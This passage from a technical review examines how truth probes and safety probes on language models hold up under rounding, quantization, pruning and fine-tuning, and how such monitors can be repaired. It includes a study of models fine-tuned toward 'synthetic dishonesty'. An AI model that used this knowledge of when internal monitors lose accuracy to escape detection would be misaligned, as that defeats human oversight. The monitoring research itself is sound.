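The choice between logistic regression and mass-mean is partly a choice of how strongly to regularise. When **C** has no inverse, a common fix is to add a constant to its diagonal. This has the same effect on the direction as adding independent noise of that variance to the training data. In the example, a constant of 1 gives the direction (1, −0.45). Its separation is 1.60 without noise, 0.79 with a noise variance of 1 and 0.44 with a variance of 4. It performs somewhat worse on the original model than the unregularised direction, but loses less after a change. A stronger penalty on a logistic-regression probe's weights should have a similar effect, since it also moves the direction towards mass-mean.

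Ordinary accuracy figures give little help in choosing how strongly to regularise a probe. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression truth probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with four levels of regularisation, and training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every level. Of the 30 features that the unregularised probe weighted most heavily, about 23 were also in the top 30 for the most weakly regularised probe, 18 for the next and only 4 for the most strongly regularised one. Probes with similar training accuracy can thus rely on largely different features, and an update that disturbs some of those features would affect the probes differently. Tiwari and colleagues used TTPD for their main analysis because its truth direction has no regularisation setting.

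TTPD should degrade by an amount between those of the other two supervised methods. It calculates its general truth direction from averages, much as mass-mean does, so independent noise should affect that part of the score similarly. But its polarity direction comes from a logistic regression, which may rely on low-variance directions. How much this matters depends on the weight β that the final classifier gives to polarity. If β is small, the probe should degrade like a mass-mean probe trained on both kinds of statement.

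Logistic-regression weights also change more than class averages when only the training sample changes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied activations from the written reasoning of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They inserted each activation vector into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the answer was correct. Probes trained to predict this label on different parts of the data had weights with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the differences between class means. Any two of the training sets shared three-quarters of their questions, so independent samples would probably have agreed less. The probes did not measure truth, but truth probes use the same kind of calculation. Mehrafarin and Konstas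 attribute the gap to weights that only cancel noise, like the −0.9 in the example.

### Why CCS depends on its random start

CCS can also be unstable because its results depend on the random starting point of training. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They read the activations either at the answer (the word that differs between the two halves of a pair) or at the full stop after it. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for seven of the datasets.

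| Dataset | At the answer (%) | At the full stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

CCS reached about the same accuracy from every starting point on simple statements, but its accuracy varied greatly with the starting point on EntailmentBank and SNLI, which test whether one statement follows from others. If someone retrained CCS after a model update and its accuracy on SNLI fell by ten points, they could not tell from one run whether the update or the new starting point caused the drop.

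Schouten and Bloem then removed parts of the CCS loss to see what each does. On five datasets where CCS worked well, removing the consistency loss, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, lowered accuracy by at most six points. Removing the confidence loss lowered it by 26 to 35 points. The confidence loss seems to do more than rule out a useless probe that gives every input a probability of 0.5, which is the usual explanation for it. Schouten and Bloem ruled out such a probe in two other ways, by fixing the length of **w** and by removing directions in which the training activations do not vary, but the probes without the confidence loss still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy.

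They found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions with high variance. A probability near 0 or 1 requires a score far from zero, and for a **w** of fixed length, such scores occur only along directions in which the activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the leading high-variance directions. They could satisfy the loss by finding a direction in which the activations vary little and both statements in a pair score near zero. Both probabilities are then near 0.5 and add up to about 1, whatever the statements mean.

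CCS tends to favor high-variance directions, while logistic regression gives extra weight to low-variance directions when they help separate the classes. This difference suggests that independent noise should harm CCS directions less than logistic-regression directions. It also suggests that CCS should be more vulnerable to updates that change which feature varies most, at least if someone refits it afterwards. No one appears to have tested either prediction.

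### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem argue that the variation the two halves of a pair have in common should be small relative to their total variation. One of their two formulas measures this for a direction **w** as

λ = Var(**w** · (**x̃**₊ + **x̃**₋)) / [Var(**w** · **x̃**₊) + Var(**w** · **x̃**₋)].

λ is 0 if the halves always have equal and opposite scores, because the scores then sum to zero. It is 1 if the scores are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. Finding the direction with the smallest λ is an eigenvalue problem, where each solution is a direction (an eigenvector) and its λ (an eigenvalue). Standard software solves it exactly, without a random start. The other formula subtracts the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing by it.

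On datasets where CCS gave the same result every time, both eigenvalue formulas matched it almost exactly. On SNLI, the 30 CCS runs ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy at the answer, while the subtraction formula reached 82% and the ratio formula 73%. The eigenvalue methods don't depend on a random start, but on SNLI they were less accurate than the best CCS run. They also avoid a failure of CRC-TPC, which always takes the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences. At the full stop in the cities dataset, that direction classified only 51% of statements correctly, while the direction with the second-greatest variance classified 97% correctly. An update that swapped the order of two such directions could therefore sharply raise or lower the accuracy of a refit CRC-TPC probe.

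The eigenvalues also help explain why CCS was unreliable on some datasets. Several directions were about equally consistent on those datasets, whereas one eigenvalue stood out on the datasets where CCS gave stable results. In COPA, one of the unreliable cases, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The most consistent direction tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant, because the two options often differ in that respect too. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

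The same method can be deliberately set up to find several directions. Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The first three eigenvectors separated true statements from false ones, statements with the right country from those with the wrong one, and affirmative statements from negated ones. This reproduces the structure that TTPD finds with labels, although building the four versions requires knowing the right country for each city.

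### What noise does to a contrast pair

We can use the eigenvalue formulas to work out how noise would affect the search for a direction. We can split each score into a contrast part, which has opposite signs in the two halves, and a common part, which is the same in both. In a hypothetical example, the contrast part has a variance of 3.6 and the common part 0.4 along the truth direction, compared with 2.8 and 1.2 along a rival direction for sentiment. The next table shows how the eigenvalues change when noise with a variance of 4 affects both directions. The noise is either independent in the two halves or identical in both.

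| Noise | Ratio: truth | Ratio: sentiment | Gap | Difference: truth | Difference: sentiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −6.4 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| independent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −6.4 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| identical | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Independent noise pushes both eigenvalues of the ratio formula towards 1, the value for unrelated scores, and halves the gap between them. With the subtraction formula, the noise cancels on average and leaves only the products of the two halves' scores, so the gap stays the same, but estimates from a limited number of pairs become less precise.

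A smaller gap can make the estimated direction less stable. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) applies the Davis–Kahan theorem to linear probes. The theorem limits the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions to roughly the estimation error divided by the gap. With an error of 0.1, a gap of 0.4 limits the angle to about 14 degrees, while a gap of 0.2 allows about 30. Simulated data followed the bound, but Huang did not test it on a language model. The bound only limits how large the angle can be, so a probe with a small gap may still be stable.

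Noise that is identical in both halves appears in their sum but not in their difference. Truth remains the most consistent direction if the noise affects all directions equally. But if it affects only the truth direction, the ratio eigenvalue for truth rises to 1.1 while the one for sentiment stays at 0.6, so a refit probe would track sentiment instead.

A frozen CCS probe's direction is already fixed, so these problems don't arise. Comparing the two halves of a pair cancels any noise they share. When the noise is independent, the comparison doubles the signal but multiplies the noise by only √2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 40% higher than for a score from one half. This advantage comes from using pairs, so a supervised probe can have it too. For example, the logistic-regression baseline in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023)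 used the activations of both halves.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Retraining CCS after an update raises a further problem, because a low loss does not show that the probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city, regardless of which answer is correct. Such a probe gives the "Yes" version of the question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero.

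The second theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers to the questions without changing its loss. The change replaces each probability *p* with 1 − *p* wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, so 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original one rewards only those near 0.

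The theorems prove that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues state, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. With 4,096 activations and a few hundred training pairs, a linear probe can produce almost any pattern of answers on those pairs, but the pattern will carry over to new questions only if the model represents something that matches it. The feature the probe learns then depends on the prompt, the optimiser and how prominent each feature is in the activations. If an update makes another feature more prominent, a refit CCS probe could learn that feature instead, with no increase in the loss. Detecting the switch would require some labelled questions, or other statements known to be true or false.

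### Translation and attenuation

Changes can also be grouped by how they affect a frozen probe's scores. Translation adds the same amount to every score, attenuation weakens the signal relative to the noise, and rotation turns the direction that separates the classes away from **w**. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared translation and attenuation in artificial data with 1,200 examples and 64 dimensions. The slope in the last column comes from regressing the new scores on the old ones.

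| Change | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, refit threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| large translation | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| attenuation to 0.6 of the signal | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| attenuation to 0.3 of the signal | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |
| translation and attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 0.69 |

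A large translation reduced accuracy almost to chance without changing AUROC. Refitting only the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that retraining the whole probe would have regained. After attenuation, refitting the threshold recovered 17% in the milder case and 37% in the more severe one, because changing the threshold cannot restore lost signal.

The regression in Varshney's table can distinguish these failures. Translation changes the intercept but leaves the slope at 1, while attenuation lowers the slope and scatters the points around the line. The test requires scores from both versions of the model on the same inputs, but no truth labels. Varshney created the changes artificially, so the experiment shows how to recognise each failure but not how often it happens.

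There are reasons to expect compression to translate a probe's scores, shifting them all by about the same amount. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) notes that each layer adds its output to that of the layer below, so errors accumulate with depth. Over 16 layers, the total error would grow 16-fold if every layer added the same small error, but only fourfold if the errors were independent and partly cancelled. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) found that compressing a robot-control model to 2 bits moved one of its internal readouts by almost the same amount at each of 19 steps. The readout was not a truth probe, and 2 bits is extreme compression, but a similar offset in the activations a probe reads could translate its scores.

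The same offset can affect the supervised methods differently. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the false-positive rate in the first example is 13% for the corrected probe and 31% for the mass-mean probe. An update that adds 0.5 to both activations raises these rates to 15% and 50%. An update that instead adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second raises them to 85% and 50%. As with correlated noise, the effect on the corrected probe depends on whether the change resembles the variation it learned to cancel.

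CCS should do best when the change shifts activations by a constant offset, as long as it has both halves of each pair, because an offset shared by both halves cancels. If the offset differs between "Yes" and "No", recomputing the mean for each half on a batch of new pairs removes it. A supervised probe could get similar protection by recomputing its mean on new unlabeled statements, provided that the share of true statements has not changed much.

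### Rotation and the noise floor

To look for rotation, researchers usually fit a direction before and after a change and calculate the cosine similarity between the two. But two estimates differ even if nothing has changed, because each comes from a limited sample. Varshney calculates how similar two mass-mean directions should be when they come from separate halves of the same data. Let *n* be the number of examples in each class, *d* the number of activations, and ρ the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single activation. The expected cosine similarity is about

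1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*.

The formula follows from the sampling noise in each estimate. If δ is the true distance between the class means and σ is the standard deviation, each half of the data gives the true difference plus noise with a variance of 4σ²/*n* in every activation. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so the expected dot product of the two estimates is δ². But the noise raises the expected squared length of each estimate to δ² + 4*d*σ²/*n*. Dividing the expected dot product by this squared length gives the formula. With 512 examples per class, 4,096 activations and a ρ of 10, the result is only 0.76.

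Varshney calls this value the noise floor and measured it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With 256 prompts per class, the directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine between 0.979 and 0.994, depending on the layer. An earlier study of another model reported a cosine of 0.996 between the directions before and after compression, but didn't give the sample size. Varshney argues that we can't conclude from this figure that the direction survived, because sampling alone might produce a similar one.

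Varshney then simulated compressing the Qwen model's weights to 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (INT4), with 89 prompts per class. Because compression might make the estimates noisier, Varshney measured a separate baseline within each compressed model by comparing random halves of that model's data. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement. At 4 bits, it was 0.9647, compared with a baseline of 0.9803. The difference was more than twice the baseline's standard deviation of 0.0052, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. The test could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.01, so it could have missed a small rotation at 8 bits. Both results come from one model and a direction for refusal, not truth.

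A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees. In the two-activation example, suppose the difference between the class means turns by 15 degrees while the covariance stays the same. The frozen mass-mean probe loses less than 4% of its separation whichever way the difference turns. The frozen corrected probe loses 27% if it turns one way and gains 20% if it turns the other. A rotation that barely affects a mass-mean probe could therefore affect a logistic-regression probe much more. Even after the 27% loss, though, the corrected probe's separation in this example is 1.67, well above the mass-mean probe's 0.96.

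Each method also needs its own baseline for rotation. Varshney's formula applies to mass-mean directions. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 across training samples, compared with only about 0.83 for logistic-regression weights. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between CCS runs that differed only in their random start. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. A cosine similarity of 0.83 between the old and new directions would be strong evidence of rotation for a mass-mean probe with a baseline of 0.99, but could be ordinary variation for logistic regression or CCS.

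## Do numerical noise and compression break a probe?

Rounding errors barely affect a probe that reads the prompt, and storing the model's weights in 8 or 4 bits (quantization) usually affects it only slightly more. Removing half of the weights (pruning) does far more damage. Researchers seem to have tested only one of the four methods compared here, logistic regression, under rounding and quantization, but one pruning study covers all four.

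### Changing the batch size or the number format

Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. A third of the probes used logistic regression, and the rest were small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations produced at a batch size of 4 in one number format, then froze the probe and changed the batch size to 8 or 16, the number format, or both.

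The formats were float32, bfloat16 and float16. The last two both use 16 bits, but float16 uses more of them for precision. Between 8 and 16, for example, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/16, while float16 can store multiples of 1/128. This makes float16 eight times finer, and changing the batch size disturbed the activations about eight times less in float16 than in bfloat16. However, float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504, and some activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded this limit. At three of the four layers, the model then produced only invalid values, so Khatri excluded those runs because a probe had nothing to classify.

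The other changes hardly affected probes that read the last token of the prompt. Accuracy stayed the same in 74% of 1,392 comparisons and never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, a net change of five reviews in a test set of 1,066. Only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts, including those on generated text.

The errors behaved like random noise. The activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far from one another, as they would be if each batch size added its own random error. If larger batches had pushed the activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would have equaled the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. Relative to the size of the activations, the errors were typically only 1.6 times larger in the deeper layers than in the third.

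A logistic-regression probe is most vulnerable to noise in directions where the activations vary little. The noise Khatri measured was generally largest where the activations varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 50 directions of greatest variance. If the noise exactly matched the activations' pattern of variation, it would reduce the separation between true and false statements by the same proportion for logistic-regression and mass-mean probes. But the measurement omits thousands of directions with less variance, some of which a logistic-regression probe may use. The probes' nearly unchanged verdicts are therefore better evidence of stability than the pattern of the noise.

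Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't compare these changes with the effect of retraining a probe from another random seed. The batch sizes, 4 to 16, are also small for a commercial service. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to such changes than these probes, because safety probes must work at low false-positive rates and on harder examples that lie closer to the threshold.

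### Why the text matters more than the arithmetic

Verdicts changed much more often for probes applied to generated text. A model generates text by scoring every possible next token, and in Khatri's runs it always chose the one with the highest score. If two tokens have scores of 12.02 and 12.00, bfloat16 rounds both to 12, so a small difference earlier in the calculation can determine which one the model chooses. The rest of the text can then differ too.

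In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, but changed only 0.14% of probe verdicts on the same activations. The top two of the model's roughly 100,000 possible tokens often have nearly equal scores, while the two classes a probe separates are usually far apart.

Khatri compared the verdicts in pairs of runs, separating inputs whose generated tokens matched at every recorded position from those whose tokens differed at one or more.

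| Token the probe reads | Changed verdicts, all inputs | Changed verdicts, matching text | Changed verdicts, diverged text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

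The diverged column contains the same inputs in every row. For these inputs, 0.11% of the verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, where both runs had processed identical text, and 12.87% changed by the 20th generated token. For inputs whose text kept matching, the rate never rose above 0.15%, even though the rounding errors were still present.

Coarser rounding made the text diverge more often, but it had little effect on the share of verdicts that changed once the text had diverged. That share was between 12.5% and 15.8% for all the batch sizes and formats Khatri compared.

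The probes were about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text, with average differences of less than a quarter of a point. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so the switches mostly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0005.

Most truth probes read the end of a supplied statement, so they fall in the stable case. A probe that reads the model's own answers would face text that changes between runs, but a changed verdict wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. If a model answers "Paris" in one run and "Lyon" in another, the probe should score the two answers differently. Khatri's labels described the original review or message, which stayed the same, so every changed verdict there was an inconsistency. Developers can prevent the divergence between runs by using software that adds numbers in the same order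 at every batch size.

### How much noise does it take?

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) added artificial noise to activations from five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. To study what the paper calls "synthetic dishonesty", Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune an "honest" version of each model on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible but incorrect ones. Logistic-regression probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. These probes identify which version produced the activations, not whether a statement is true.

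In the first test, Zolfaghari added independent Gaussian noise to each activation. With the most noise, a standard deviation of 2, AUROC in the late layers was at least 0.98 in every model. In the early layers, it fell to 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.67 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the two Gemma models, it stayed at about 1 at every depth.

Zolfaghari points out a flaw in this test, which added noise only to the dishonest versions' activations. Noise in one class does less damage than noise in both. For example, if the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1 and the class averages are 4 apart, the AUROC is 0.998. Adding noise with a variance of 16 to one class lowers it to 0.83, while adding the noise to both lowers it to 0.75.

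Zolfaghari later added noise to both classes and reported AUROCs from 0.498 in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.859 in a layer of Pythia-1.4B, but did not state the noise level. The study also compares the distance between the class averages with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. AUROC stayed above 0.96 in layers where the distance was more than about 16 times that standard deviation, and was generally below 0.80 where it was less than 4 times. Because the reported range ends at 0.859, it is consistent with the AUROCs above 0.96 only if it describes the weakest layers or heavier noise.

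The size of the noise relative to the distance between class averages helps explain why the early layers did badly. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the class averages were only 0.05 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 was 40 times as large as the difference the probe had to detect. The same noise disturbs later layers much less because their class averages are further apart.

Even the mildest of these noise levels was roughly twenty times larger than ordinary bfloat16 rounding error, relative to the length of the activation vector. For another experiment, Zolfaghari measured the average length of the activation vectors in that first layer as about 31. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 activations has a length of 6.4, or about a fifth of that. Khatri's rounding errors in bfloat16 were about a hundredth of the vector's length.

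Another control makes the results harder to apply to truth probes. Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes also distinguished the models in each pair, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. The probes in the noise tests may therefore have detected traces of fine-tuning as well as any effect of the incorrect answers. However, the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, which suggests that they are mostly separate. Zolfaghari doesn't say whether the probes were kept frozen when the noise was added or were trained on noisy activations.

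### INT8, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. INT8 uses 8 bits per weight, which allows up to 256 evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, the values are about 0.0055 apart, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.342. With 4 bits and even spacing, the values would be about 0.1 apart, and the same weight would become 0.3. NF4 is a 4-bit format that places its 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

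GPTQ and AWQ both round a model's weights, usually to 4 bits, and use sample text to determine which rounding errors matter. GPTQ rounds the weights in stages and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest activations and rescales them before rounding, so that they lose less precision. SmoothQuant makes it possible to round both weights and activations to 8 bits.

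### Frozen probes after quantization and LoRA

Duan tested frozen logistic-regression probes on models compressed in all of these ways and on models fine-tuned with LoRA. The probes read the last token of a prompt in Gemma-2-2B-it or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at one of six layers. The four tasks were to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell prompts the model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. For each combination of model, task and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different 85% of the training data.

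Testing every probe after 12 updates would have given 2,880 results, which Duan calls cells. Gemma had no public GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant version, which left 2,520. Duan set three criteria before the full run:

- A cell was eligible if the probe's AUROC on the original model was at least 0.75, and all 2,520 met this condition.
- A "big drop" was a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.
- An "operational failure" was an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it had been before.

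| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

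Of the 840 quantization cells, 16 had a big drop, compared with nearly half of the fine-tuning cells. With the threshold for a big drop set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the share of cells above it stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The contrast held in both models. It is compatible with Varshney's finding that 4-bit rounding turned a refusal direction by about 15 degrees, because a probe can still separate its classes after a turn of that size if they are far enough apart.

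Merging a LoRA adapter into the model's weights or keeping it separate made almost no difference to the probes. QLoRA, which trains the adapter on a model already compressed to NF4, damaged the probes most. But Duan tested QLoRA only with safety training, while the LoRA results average over general, safety and privacy training, so the gap may partly reflect the training data.

The 2,520 cells are not fully independent, because each group of five probes was trained on overlapping samples of the same data and all the cells come from two models. Duan's confidence intervals assume independence, so they are probably too narrow. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but the small differences among the quantization methods might not.

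If quantization shifted all the scores by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change. Duan also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, but reports it for quantization and fine-tuning combined.

### Differences between the monitored properties

The four tasks differed greatly. These figures combine all 12 updates:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
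|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| high-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| prompts to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

Probes for personal information accounted for 360 of the 768 big drops. Quantization caused only 16 big drops in total, so fine-tuning must have caused a big drop in more than 80% of the cells for personal information. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates taught the model to remove personal information from text, which directly changed how the model handled the information these probes were trained to detect. Duan also suggests that such fine-grained information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning could displace more easily. These probes were also the weakest to begin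 with, so a smaller drop was enough for them to count as failures.

However, training a model on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it. Refusal probes remained comparatively stable after Duan fine-tuned the models on safety and refusals. We therefore can't assume that a truth probe will behave like either the fragile privacy probe or the more stable refusal probe.

Recall could also fall sharply when AUROC barely changed. Probes for high-stakes situations lost only 0.014 in AUROC but missed another 11.7% of positive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. This measurement is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one or two false alarms.

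Duan could partly predict which probes would degrade, using information available before testing the updated model. For types of update absent from the predictor's training data, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. A developer with many probes could use such predictions to decide which to test first.

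### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost performance in most of the cases Duan checked, but it needs labels. Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map **A** that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe scores the result:

*s* = **w** · (**Ax**) + *b*.

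Duan tested this repair on 216 cells covering three updates. Realignment repaired 111 of them, and the other 105 didn't need repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but recovery was close to complete. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Shuffling the pairs of activations or using random rotations made the scores worse, so the map had to match each new activation to the right old one.

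This calculation doesn't depend on how the probe was trained. If **A** is a matrix, scoring **Ax** with **w** is the same as scoring **x** with the weight vector **A**ᵀ**w**, so the method should also work for mass-mean, TTPD and CCS probes. It would suit CCS particularly well because it uses no labels and preserves which end of the direction means "true", which someone would have to work out again after retraining CCS. But the repair requires access to the old model, and Duan tested it only with logistic regression.

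### Truth probes on quantized models

Duan's frozen probes were built to detect something other than truth. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu and colleagues tested truth probes, but trained new ones on each model's activations. They used logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in its original 16-bit form and after 4-bit compression with AWQ. They trained the probes on statements about five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy rose steeply through the lower layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones, with very similar results for both versions.

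Accuracy may not reflect all of the damage. Fu and colleagues also measured how well the true and false classes were separated, by dividing the variance between them by the variance within them, and found the best separation in the original model. A probe can stay close to 100% accurate while the two classes move closer together, but a smaller further change could then cause errors.

The study tested 2-bit compression only on the models' written answers. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still judged 95% to 97% of affirmative statements correctly, compared with 97% at 16 bits. In the weaker of two 2-bit versions, accuracy fell to 68% on affirmative statements and 49% on negated ones. Larger models lost much less accuracy. A 2-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly, compared with 98% for the original. A probe trained on the small 2-bit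 model's activations could help show whether the model still represented the truth of the statements it misjudged, which remains an open question.

### All four methods on a pruned model

Most of the same researchers also tested pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression, mass-mean, CCS and TTPD probes on the same pruned models in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*. This fills the compression gaps in the earlier table of tested combinations and is an exception to the statement there that no study appears to have tested all four kinds of probe under the same change.

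Their main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it acts on, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. Removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 8.3 to 12.0. The researchers trained new probes at layer 12 on affirmative and negated statements from five topics and tested them on a sixth. The table gives average accuracy over 12 sets of statements, with standard deviations. The last column shows TPLO, their own pruning method, which removes different shares of the weights in different layers.

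| Probe | Original model | Half the weights removed (Wanda) | Loss | Half removed (TPLO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.2 ± 0.4% | 85.6 ± 0.6% | 7.6 points | 87.9 ± 0.4% |
| Logistic regression | 90.1 ± 1.3% | 77.8 ± 2.5% | 12.2 points | 80.8 ± 2.0% |
| Mass-mean | 90.2 ± 0.5% | 74.9 ± 1.8% | 15.3 points | 79.3 ± 1.8% |
| CCS | 82.2 ± 7.7% | 55.2 ± 2.4% | 27.0 points | 60.2 ± 4.8% |

TTPD lost the least accuracy and CCS lost the most under all four pruning methods that Fu and colleagues tried. Logistic regression lost about 2 to 3.5 points less than mass-mean under each method, a gap about as large as the standard deviations. The paper reports similar results for its pruning methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B.

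CCS fell almost to chance on the same activations from which TTPD reached 86%, so much of the information about truth was still there. Unlucky random starts probably don't explain the whole drop, because the results varied less after Wanda pruning than before it. Pruning also reduced the separation between true and false statements. CCS has no labels to guide it towards truth, so it may have settled on another feature that had become more prominent. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

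The averages combine very different results for affirmative and negated statements. On affirmative statements about cities, Wanda pruning reduced accuracy by 6 points for TTPD, 9 for logistic regression and 16 for mass-mean. On negated statements about cities, mass-mean lost only 5 points, while TTPD lost 18 and logistic regression lost 27. Misplaced thresholds may explain part of these losses. AUROC would help to show this, but the paper reports only accuracy.

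To protect the layers with the clearest truth signal, Fu and colleagues removed fewer weights from them and more from the others, but the probes did slightly worse than after uniform pruning. TPLO, which also accounts for where the most important weights are, recovered 2 to 5 points for each kind of probe.

These results come from refit probes, so they don't test the prediction that noise harms a frozen logistic-regression probe more than a frozen mass-mean one.

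### Mass-mean, TTPD and CCS under rounding

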